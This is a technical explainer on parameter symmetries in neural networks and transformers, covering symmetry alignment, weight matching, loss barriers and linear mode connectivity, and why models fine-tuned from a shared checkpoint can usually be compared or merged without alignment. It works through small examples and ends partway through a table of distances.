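# Why models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint usually need no symmetry alignment

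## What does symmetry alignment correct?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from which further training can start. Developers of language models usually pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training the pretrained checkpoint further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

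Model diffing compares two models' internals to find out what such a round of training changed. It can use the weights or the activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes an input. Some methods subtract one model's activations from the other's, and some train a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that covers both models. Subtraction makes sense only if neuron 512, for example, does the same job in both models. This assignment of roles to neuron indices, and to directions in activation space, is called the model's basis.

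Two networks can give the same output for every input even if their neurons are in a different order or their internal directions differ by a rotation. Comparing them directly would show large differences despite their identical behavior. Symmetry alignment finds the reordering or rotation and undoes it before the comparison.

Networks trained separately from different random starting weights generally need symmetry alignment, but researchers usually skip it when comparing a fine-tuned model with its own checkpoint. The same division appears in work on model merging, which combines several networks by averaging or adding their weights. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), develops an alignment algorithm for networks with different initialisations. For models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, the thesis uses task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the checkpoint's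 weights.

### The symmetries of a transformer

Here, a symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has several kinds of symmetry. It carries one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. The formulas below follow Li and Shen (2026), *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, and treat vectors as rows, so xW is the vector x multiplied by the matrix W.

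**Reordering MLP neurons.** A standard MLP computes φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where φ acts on each neuron separately. One column of W₁, one entry of b₁ and one row of W₂ belong to each neuron. Moving all three together changes nothing, so for any permutation matrix P (a matrix that only reorders entries) the following is a symmetry:

W₁ → W₁P, b₁ → b₁P, W₂ → PᵀW₂

An MLP with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*). Only the random seed determines which of these equivalent arrangements a training run ends in.

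**Reordering attention heads.** An attention block consists of several heads, each with four weight matrices: Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). The queries and keys set how much each token draws from every other token, and the values and outputs set what it draws. The block adds up the contributions of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For any permutation π of the heads:

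(Qᵢ, Kᵢ, Vᵢ, Oᵢ) → (Qⱼ, Kⱼ, Vⱼ, Oⱼ), with j = π(i)

**Changing the basis inside a head.** The queries and keys affect the output only through the product QKᵀ, and the values and outputs only through VO. Any invertible matrices M and N therefore cancel out of the following change:

Q → QM, K → K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, V → VN, O → N⁻¹O

Many current models restrict the query-key half of this freedom because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys in separate two-dimensional planes. M must be compatible with those rotations. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this leaves one rotation and one positive scaling per plane, so a head of dimension 128 has 128 free numbers instead of the 16,384 in an unrestricted M. RoPE does not restrict the value-output half. Grouped-query attention,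 in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, removes some more freedom because all heads in a group must share the same value rotation, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes.

**Rescaling.** Multiplying one quantity by a constant and dividing its partner by the same constant also cancels. In the gated MLPs of Llama-style models, the hidden layer is the product of a gate φ(xG) and a second branch xU, and a matrix D maps the result back to the residual stream. For any invertible diagonal matrix S:

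U → US, D → S⁻¹D

An attention head's output also stays the same if Q is multiplied by a nonzero number c and K is divided by c, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this still holds with RoPE. In networks whose neurons use relu (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), a neuron's incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive factor and its outgoing weights divided by the same factor without changing the network's output.

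**Rotating the residual stream.** Let R be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection. If every vector in the residual stream changes from x to xR, the weights can compensate:

W → RᵀW for matrices that take their input from the stream, W → WR for matrices that add their output to it

The token embeddings belong to the second kind. The same R must apply throughout the network, because each layer only adds to the stream before passing it on.

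Whether the residual stream can be rotated freely depends on the normalisation layers, which rescale it before each block. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries. A rotation doesn't change that size, so RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R, and *ARO* (2026) sets out the resulting exact invariance of the whole transformer. RMSNorm usually also has a learned gain for each coordinate, but the next weight matrix can absorb it. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. A general rotation moves that direction, so LayerNorm as it stands permits reordering the stream's coordinates but not rotating them arbitrarily. Li and Shen, using a conversion due to Ashkboos and colleagues, fold the subtraction into the matrices that add to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and allows any rotation.

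### A worked example with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong without alignment. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, relu(x) and relu(−x), with output weights 1 and −1:

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The input and output weights of this network, A, are both (1, −1). Network B is A with its two neurons swapped, so its input and output weights are both (−1, 1). B also computes x, but the two networks' weights average to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

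The points in between follow from the same arithmetic. At a fraction a of the way from A to B, the input weights are (s, −s) and the output weights are (s, −s), with s = 1 − 2a. Because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z for every number z, the network computes

s·relu(sx) − s·relu(−sx) = s·(sx) = s²x

A quarter of the way along the path, s is ½ and the output has fallen to x/4. Comparing activations directly is misleading in the same way. For the input 3, the hidden activations of A are (3, 0) and those of B are (0, 3). Their difference is (3, −3), although the networks compute the same function and contain the same two neurons in the opposite order.

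The usual measure of the damage is the loss barrier. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as the largest rise of the loss on the straight line between two sets of weights, above the interpolated loss of the endpoints:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = maxₐ { L((1 − a)θ₁ + aθ₂) − [(1 − a)L(θ₁) + aL(θ₂)] }, for a between 0 and 1

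Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss. Some other papers subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses instead. The two definitions agree when the endpoint losses are equal. When the losses differ, the version above has the advantage of giving no barrier if the loss changes at a steady rate from one endpoint to the other.

If the small network's loss is the squared error against the target x, averaged over inputs whose mean square is 1, then the endpoints have loss 0 and the loss at fraction a is (1 − s²)². The loss peaks at the midpoint, where s = 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input, so the barrier is 1. Swapping B's neurons back makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

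Linear mode connectivity means that no notable barrier separates two trained networks. A basin is a region of weight space whose points are joined by straight low-loss lines, so A and B lie in different basins until the neurons are swapped. There is no fixed threshold for a "notable" barrier. Li and Shen describe a barrier of 0.18 in a language model as near zero, although it corresponds to a rise of about 20% in perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

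Rescaling can also produce a barrier. Give network A input weights of (10, −10) and output weights of (0.1, −0.1), and it still computes x with its neurons in the original order. Halfway between the two versions, the input weights are (5.5, −5.5) and the output weights are (0.55, −0.55), so the output is 3.025x and the barrier is about 4.1, four times as high as for the swap. In practice, rescaling matters less than reordering. Entezari and colleagues attribute this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which tends towards solutions with balanced weights, and so towards a particular scaling, but is equally likely to reach any ordering of the neurons.

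### How to find the matching

Weight matching, one of three methods in *Git Re-Basin*, looks for the ordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to the other network's. For a single hidden layer, it starts with a table of scores. The entry in row i and column j measures how well neuron i of the first network fits neuron j of the second, and equals the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The method then picks exactly one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly.

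In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 of A has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and neuron 1 of B has −1 for both, so that pair scores −2. Neuron 1 of A and neuron 2 of B score +2. The full table is

| | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, neuron 1 | −2 | 2 |
| A, neuron 2 | 2 | −2 |

Leaving the neurons where they are gives a total of −4 and swapping them gives +4, so the algorithm swaps them.

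This is harder in a deep network, because each layer's incoming weights are ordered by how the previous layer's units are numbered. Choosing all the permutations jointly is NP-hard once there are more than two layers, so no efficient exact method is known. Ainsworth and colleagues instead go through the layers in random order, solving the assignment problem for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data, but it may not find the best solution.

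Transformers need additional steps for their other symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match heads by comparing the products QKᵀ and VO, which stay the same under a change of basis inside the head. For the residual stream, they solve exactly for the rotation that best maps one model's weights onto the other's. They also use learned matching, which starts from the transformations found by weight matching and improves them by gradient descent on the interpolated network's loss.

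### Do separately trained networks need alignment?

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if networks are wide enough, most solutions that SGD finds fall into a single basin after suitable permutations. Permutation would then account for nearly all of the barriers between separately trained networks. They proved the conjecture only for a network with one hidden layer at random initialisation. Their other evidence was indirect, since nobody can search all permutations. They trained more than 3,000 networks and found that the barriers between independent runs resembled those between randomly permuted copies of one network, as expected if independent runs differed mainly by a permutation.

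*Git Re-Basin* tested the conjecture directly a year later. After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between separately trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also found none between wide versions of ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained at ResNet-20's normal width. On the much larger ImageNet collection, matching reduced the barrier by 67% without removing it. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports only a weaker form of the conjecture, in which a suitable permutation exists for each pair of networks, rather than one permutation per network that connects it with all the others at once.

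In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) found that weight matching nearly eliminated the barrier between two networks while shortening the distance between them by only about 7% for ResNet-20 and at most about 20% in any of their cases. Their explanation is that the permutations align the dominant singular vectors of each weight matrix, the few directions that contribute most to its output, and leave the rest mismatched. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks share a basis and to the size of the barrier between them.

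Early attempts to align transformers used permutations alone and left substantial barriers. In 2025, Theus and colleagues obtained much lower barriers by adding rotations of the residual stream. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and small GPT-2-style language models, each from several random starts. In 2026, Li and Shen extended the approach to publicly available pretrained models. They also made the basis changes inside heads learnable and transformed both networks in a pair, whereas earlier methods had transformed only one. The first two rows of the table come from Theus and colleagues, and the other three come from Li and Shen.

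| Pair of networks | Barrier without alignment | After weight matching | After the best learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style language models | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-L vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

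The first column of figures shows that averaging two models without alignment can produce a useless model, even when the originals have the same architecture and nearly the same abilities. The barrier of 4.60 for Pythia means that the averaged model has a perplexity of about 1,760, while each original has about 18. The averaged ViT-L classifies 0.1% of images correctly, the same as random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes.

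The table also shows that weight matching fails on the larger models. The permutations are probably not the cause. Theus and colleagues observed that learned matching left the permutations from weight matching essentially unchanged and mostly adjusted the rotation of the residual stream, and Li and Shen found that no permutation changed when they allowed it to. The rotation is large. In the vision transformers and language models that Theus and colleagues aligned, weight matching produced rotations whose angles were spread almost evenly over the full circle. The residual streams of two separately trained transformers are apparently oriented arbitrarily relative to each other, and a small error in estimating that orientation is enough to spoil the averaged model.

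It is still unclear how complete the alignment is. Li and Shen reduced the barrier between two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights from 3.74 to 0.18, but the barrier between two OLMo models with 7 billion weights only fell from 8.10 to 1.53. They used WikiText both to train the alignment and to measure the barrier, which probably makes the result look better than it is. One sign of this is that the mixture a tenth of the way along the line between the two large Pythia models has a lower perplexity than either original. On other tasks, much of the loss from averaging remains after alignment. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia model with a billion weights scores 83.9%, the average without alignment 35.5% and the average with alignment 64.4%.

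*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise reports that connectivity emerges consistently after matching in encoder-only transformers but may fail to emerge in large decoder-only language models. No general method can certify that a matching is the best available, so a barrier that remains after alignment may mean that the search missed the right transformation, or that the two networks differ in a way that no symmetry can undo.

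### Very wide networks

One recent result seems to contradict the need for alignment. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) averaged separately trained networks without permutation and found that the barrier shrinks towards zero as the networks get wider. Entezari and colleagues had already seen this in shallow networks, but their deeper ones kept high barriers at every width they tried. Ito and colleagues obtained barriers of 0.066 for VGG-11, another image classifier, at 16 times its normal width, and 0.087 for ResNet-20 at 32 times.

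The experiments cover only small image-classification tasks. The experimenters measured low barriers after recalibrating the network's output, multiplying its final scores by a constant fitted on part of the test data. Training must also include strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which pushes the weight matrices towards low rank, meaning that each uses only a few of the directions available to it. Large barriers came back with a weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.003.

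The reason for these conditions is that a very wide network with low-rank weights leaves most of its neurons almost inactive, and two such networks mostly use different neurons. Their average then contains both networks side by side with little interference. For example, suppose the two-neuron example has two spare neurons, and network A uses neurons 1 and 2 and leaves 3 and 4 at zero, while network B does the reverse. Averaging halves the input and output weights of each pair, so each pair contributes x/4 and the total is x/2. Multiplying the output by 2 recovers x.

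In this regime, the absence of a barrier does not show that the two networks share a basis. Ito and colleagues shuffled the neurons of one network at random before averaging, and accuracy remained high. The same shuffle would make any neuron-by-neuron comparison of the two networks meaningless. In the four-neuron example, such a comparison is meaningless even without a shuffle. Neuron 1 contributes half the output in A and none in B, yet after the multiplication, the average of the two computes x exactly.

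## Why does fine-tuning leave neurons and directions in place?

Papers on model merging usually answer this question in a sentence. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, state without proof that fine-tuning preserves the correspondence between hidden neurons established in pretraining, and they use this to explain why fine-tuned models merge so well. A fuller argument combines a theorem about reordering, which covers the common optimisers, with a bound on how far neurons can move before they trade places. The bound has to be checked for each model. Another argument, based on the direction of the gradient, covers rotations and rescalings, but it holds exactly only for an idealised form of training.

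### Training commutes with reordering

Let A(θ) be the weights that a training run produces from the starting weights θ, with the data, their order and every other choice held fixed, and let π be a reordering of the hidden neurons. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call the training procedure equivariant if

A(π(θ)) = π(A(θ))

In words, reordering the neurons and then training gives the same network as training and then reordering them. For plain gradient descent this takes two lines to show. A reordering leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient at the reordered weights is the reordered gradient: ∇L(πθ) = π∇L(θ). One step with learning rate η therefore gives

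πθ − η∇L(πθ) = π(θ − η∇L(θ))

and the same holds for every later step. Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients. Reordering the weights reorders these estimates along with them, so Adam is equivariant too.

Some training procedures don't treat all neurons alike. Zhu and colleagues mention one that sets each neuron's learning rate by its index, and another, dropout, that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Once the random choices are fixed, dropout treats neuron 7 differently from neuron 8. Averaged over those choices, it treats all neurons alike, and an extended version of Zhu and colleagues' result covers this case. Language model developers mostly no longer use dropout.

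In a network trained from scratch, only the random seed determines the order of the neurons, because standard initialisation makes all orderings equally likely and training, being equivariant, favours none of them. Fine-tuning starts from the checkpoint's weights, and therefore from its ordering. If someone shuffled the checkpoint's neurons and repeated two fine-tuning runs exactly, both models would come out with the same shuffle.

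Equivariance alone does not rule out later drift, because it relates two runs to each other rather than the start of a run to its end. For example, a training procedure could, as its last step, find all pairs of neurons that are each other's nearest neighbours in weight space and swap the weights within each pair. This procedure is equivariant, since the distance between two neurons does not depend on how they are numbered, and the swaps do not change the network's output. But neuron 512 may now compute what neuron 90 computed before. Real optimisers don't make such jumps, but ruling out a gradual exchange requires an argument about how far the weights move.

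### How far a neuron would have to move

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the weight vectors of the checkpoint's neurons in one layer, and let w′ᵢ be neuron i after fine-tuning. Suppose that every neuron has moved less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the checkpoint:

‖w′ᵢ − wᵢ‖ < ½‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ for every j ≠ i

By the triangle inequality,

‖w′ᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≥ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ − ‖w′ᵢ − wᵢ‖ > ‖w′ᵢ − wᵢ‖

Each fine-tuned neuron is then closer to its own old position than to any other neuron's. Identity matching, which pairs neurons with the same index, therefore minimises each neuron's distance and so the total distance across all one-to-one matchings. The same holds for weight matching, which maximises the total dot product. This is equivalent to minimising the total squared distance, because the vectors' lengths contribute the same amount to every matching. In a deep network, the argument applies to one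 layer at a time, while the neighbouring layers keep their order.

If the weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, they are √2 apart, and the limit is √2/2, or about 0.71 of a neuron's norm. This is a natural benchmark because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Trained neurons can be more alike, which lowers the limit. For two neurons of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the limit is √((1 − c)/2), or about 0.22 when c is 0.9.

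If a light fine-tuning run moves every neuron by 0.015 of its norm and a heavier run moves every neuron by 0.156, both movements are well below 0.71, by factors of 47 and 4.5. The lighter run could put a neuron at risk only if its nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9995. For the heavier run, the similarity would have to be above 0.95.

These figures are much less reassuring if they are averages over a layer, meaning the norm of the layer's weight change divided by the norm of its weights. In a layer of 10,000 perpendicular neurons of length 1, with an overall displacement of 0.015, four neurons could have passed the limit of 0.71 while the rest stayed still. With a displacement of 0.156, nearly 500 could have passed it. Without information about individual neurons, only an overall displacement below 0.01 would guarantee identity matching in this layer.

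The half-distance condition is much stricter than necessary. A neuron ends up closer to another neuron's old position only if its movement in that direction covers more than half the distance between them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so even a displacement five times as long as the neuron would usually leave the neuron closest to its own old position. Fine-tuning does not move weights at random, so this is a reason to expect identity matching after a large displacement, but not proof.

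A small displacement also limits the loss barrier. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on the loss halfway between two models. That loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²/8, where K is the largest curvature of the loss. This bound depends on curvature, whereas the limit for matching depends on the gaps between neurons, so two models can have a barrier between them even if every neuron still matches itself. A neuron that matches itself may also respond to different inputs than before, because the layers that feed it have changed too.

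### Rotations and rescalings

The half-distance argument relies on gaps between equivalent networks. Reordering leaves such gaps because two neurons are either swapped or not, but rotations and rescalings can be arbitrarily small. Rotating the residual stream by a thousandth of a degree produces an equivalent network only a tiny distance away, so a network could in principle gradually change basis.

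The size of the displacement still limits how far fine-tuning can rotate a weight matrix. Rotating every direction of the matrix by an angle φ moves it by 2 sin(φ/2) times its norm. A displacement of 0.015 times the norm therefore allows a uniform rotation of at most 0.9 degrees, and 0.156 times the norm allows about 9 degrees, although a rotation confined to a few directions could be larger. A rotation with angles spread over the full circle, like those Theus and colleagues found between separately trained transformers, would require a displacement of about 1.4 times the norm.

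The direction of the gradient is another reason to expect little sliding. The orbit of a network is the set of all weights that a symmetry can turn its weights into. The loss is constant along the orbit, so its gradient has no component in that direction. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this for any differentiable symmetry. If ψ(θ, α) is the transformed network and α = 0 means no change, then

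⟨∇L(θ), ∂ψ/∂α⟩ = 0 at α = 0

This holds throughout training and for any data, including each mini-batch (the small sample used for a single step). So the sampling noise in the gradient doesn't point along the orbit either.

The simplest example is the model y = abx, which Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, work through with other letters. Multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by it changes nothing, so the orbit is a curve on which ab is constant. Its direction at the point (a, b) is (a, −b). The loss depends only on the product p = ab, so its gradient is L′(p)·(b, a), and

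(a, −b) · L′(p)(b, a) = L′(p)(ab − ab) = 0

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate −L′(p)b and b at the rate −L′(p)a, which gives

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2abL′(p) + 2abL′(p) = 0

The difference a² − b² therefore keeps its starting value. If the model starts at a = 2 and b = 1 and learns to compute 3x, it ends at about a = 2.20 and b = 1.36. Infinitely many other pairs have the product 3, but gradient flow from this starting point always leads to this one.

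The example is a little too favourable because it contains a rescaling but no rotation. In an attention head without rotary position embeddings, the conserved quantities for the queries and keys are the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that these and their counterparts for the values and outputs are the only independent ones. For a head of dimension 128, QᵀQ − KᵀK is a symmetric matrix with 8,256 independent entries. That is 8,128 fewer than the free numbers in M, and the missing ones correspond to rotations. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) explain in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* that, for a product of two matrices, a direction of symmetry gives a conserved quantity only if the matrix that generates it is symmetric. Rotations give none because the matrices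 that generate them are antisymmetric.

So gradient flow can rotate a network even though it never moves along the orbit at any instant, just as a driver can shift a car sideways into a parking space by going forwards and backwards with the wheels turned. Nguyen and Montúfar study a small example, the model y = abx, in which the starting value of a² − b² determines which of the equivalent solutions gradient flow reaches. If a and b are 2×2 matrices, the conserved quantities narrow the solutions only to a family with one remaining degree of freedom, a rotation, which depends on the path that training takes. For small loops, the net rotation grows with the area that the path encloses, so halving a loop's dimensions cuts the rotation to about a quarter. A short fine-tuning run should therefore produce little rotation, though this is an estimate, not a guarantee.

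A shared checkpoint doesn't align the weights that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to a model. LoRA freezes the checkpoint and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that this product has the same kind of conserved quantities. It also has the same freedom of basis, and each run normally draws new random starting values for the two matrices. Researchers can therefore compare the products from two LoRA runs directly, but not the separate matrices.

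### Finite steps and weight decay

Real training takes steps of finite size. For y = abx with the loss ½(ab − t)², where t is the target, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²(ab − t)²

Starting from a = 2 and b = 1 with a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives a = 2.1 and b = 1.2, and a² − b² drifts from 3 to 2.97. This drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps covers about the same distance with about half the drift, so the low learning rates usual in fine-tuning help keep it small.

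Conservation can fail badly at high learning rates. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis studied the same model at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature of the loss reaches about 2/η and the weights begin to oscillate. In runs from three random starts, a² − b² changed by an amount comparable to its starting value, bringing the two weights closer to equal size.

Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks a and b in proportion to their size, which reduces a² − b² exponentially. Kunin and colleagues derived a formula that combines weight decay with finite steps, and its predictions closely matched the measured values in a VGG-16 image classifier over 100 passes through the training data. But weight decay does not directly rotate the weights. It pulls them straight towards zero, which is perpendicular to the rotation's orbit because a rotation leaves the size of the weights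 unchanged.

Nguyen and Montúfar tested the conserved quantities in a small six-layer language model trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps with plain SGD and no weight decay. As a control, they replaced the difference QᵀQ − KᵀK with the sum QᵀQ + KᵀK, which is not expected to stay constant. In many parts of the model, the difference drifted less than the sum, particularly for queries and keys. For the values and outputs in two layers, this was true only for the first 5,000 steps. So the conservation is approximate and can weaken over a long run, even with an optimiser that suits the theory. The experiment does not measure rotation, which these quantities do not constrain.

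### Adam and the coordinate axes

The argument from the gradient's direction does not hold for Adam, which is used to train most language models. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the update is generally no longer perpendicular to the orbit. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) stresses that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the learning dynamics. Adam's rescaling, for example, commutes with reordering the weights but not with rotating them.

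Adam's first step changes every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size. When the model y = abx starts again from a = 2 and b = 1, both weights therefore grow by the same amount. This preserves a − b, whereas gradient flow preserves a² − b². If all later steps did the same, the model would end at about a = 2.30 and b = 1.30. It would compute 3x, like the solution that gradient flow reaches, but lie at a different point on the orbit.

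In transformers, Adam seems to favour the coordinate axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream makes no difference to the output, so features could just as well point in arbitrary directions and spread over many coordinates. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values in a typical layer of a model with 200 million weights. Kurtosis, which indicates how often extreme values occur, should be about 3 if the axes have no special role. They found that it was far higher, and that it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the activations.

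Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause by elimination. Replacing LayerNorm with a form of RMSNorm did not remove the effect. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they rotated the trained model's weights, and the loss hardly changed. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the extreme values appeared along the axes the layers computed in, not those of the stream. This left Adam as the main candidate, though they called their conclusion provisional. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the effect in a language model with 12 million weights and found that it disappeared when SGD replaced Adam.

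Adam can move weights along an orbit during fine-tuning, so the conserved quantities don't guarantee that the basis stays fixed. But Adam favours the same axes before and after fine-tuning. If pretraining has already aligned some features with those axes, further training with Adam should be less likely to rotate those features away, though none of these experiments tests this directly. Favoured axes don't give separately trained models a common basis, because a feature that lines up with coordinate 40 in one model may line up with coordinate 900 in another.

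### Removing the symmetries from the architecture

If separately trained networks are hard to average because their neurons are ordered arbitrarily, then networks whose neurons can't be reordered should average well even from different random starts. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. In their main design, they fixed some of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants throughout training, in different positions for each neuron, so that swapping two neurons would require changing fixed weights. A second design keeps all weights trainable but replaces the activation function with one that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix.

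The experiment used at least five pairs of networks of each kind. The two networks in a pair had the same fixed constants but were trained from different random starts. The table gives the barrier at the midpoint, relative to the average of the two endpoint losses. Only the networks in the second column of figures were aligned, using the methods of *Git Re-Basin*.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, after matching | Mixing activation function | Fixed weights |
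|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet at 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph neural network, ogbn-arXiv | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The fixed weights removed most of the barrier in every row, and more of it than matching did. Yet Lim and colleagues report that the trained networks were often about as far apart in weight space as standard ones. This suggests that the barrier comes mainly from the ordering of the neurons rather than distance.

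The mixing activation function helped much less, although Lim and colleagues prove that it has no permutation symmetry either. They also found that the fixed weights worked well only when they were much larger than ordinary starting weights. A likely reason is that a weak asymmetry rules out exact swaps but still allows swaps that barely change the output. The neurons must be clearly different from each other for their order to be stable, just as the half-distance condition requires a wide gap between them.

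The experiment is a good but imperfect causal test. Large constants change more than the symmetry, since the modified networks also overfit less and can take longer to train. The ResNet of normal width still had a barrier of 0.934, with a standard deviation of 0.72 between pairs. The networks in the table are not transformers, so we can learn little from the results about rotations of the residual stream. Like a shared checkpoint, the fixed weights give two networks a common reference for which neuron is which. But a checkpoint sets every weight rather than just some, and only at the start, after which fine-tuning can change them all.

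## Are fine-tuned models joined by a low-loss line?

Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint should average well without alignment if fine-tuning leaves the checkpoint's neurons and directions in place. Researchers have tested such pairs for loss barriers, first among image classifiers and later among language models, and found no notable barrier between most of them.

### Copying a network in mid-training

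In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end on the same images, with a different random order and different random alterations for each copy. They then measured the classification error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends, and treated anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

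With k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, had almost no barrier even then. In all the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as k increased, and it vanished long before the networks had finished learning:

| Network and data | Training completed when the barrier vanishes | Test error at that point | Final test error |
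|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies made later also have less training left, so they have less time to drift apart. To rule out this explanation, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and trained every pair of copies for the full length, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. This version resembles a long fine-tuning run from a checkpoint, except that the training data stay the same.

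The copies did not have to stay close together for the barrier to vanish. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, copies made at the point where the barrier vanishes ended up separated by more than half the distance a network covers in its whole training. For ResNet-50, the figure was about a quarter. In the smaller networks, the distance between the copies shrank gradually as k increased, with no visible change where the barrier disappeared. The copies classified about as many test images differently without a barrier as with one.

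### Fine-tuning on new images

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, extended the test to fine-tuning on new data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on 50,000 images from each of four sources. One was CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. The other three were the photographs, clipart and quick drawings in DomainNet, which show the same 345 kinds of object. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each source from random weights.

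They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned on the same data, and some of the interpolated networks did slightly better than both fine-tuned networks. There were clear barriers between networks trained from random weights. Their ResNet-50 had no batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations using stored averages. This makes the result easier to interpret, because mismatched activation statistics can produce a barrier on their own, as Song and Zheng point out.

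Unlike the other runs, the fine-tuned runs shared a starting point, and that starting point was already trained. To separate these two factors, Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs on the DomainNet images from identical random weights. This lowered the barriers only slightly. A shared start is therefore not enough to remove them, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result at k = 0.

Two runs that start from identical random weights have the same neuron order at first, but their neurons have no settled roles, and the order of the first training examples may decide which neuron takes on which role. Training from scratch also gives neurons more opportunity to swap roles. On clipart, the weights moved about four times as far from their starting point in the runs from random weights as in the fine-tuned runs.

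Neyshabur and colleagues also measured the distances between the trained networks:

| Data | Two fine-tuned runs | Two runs from random weights | Fine-tuned run and checkpoint |
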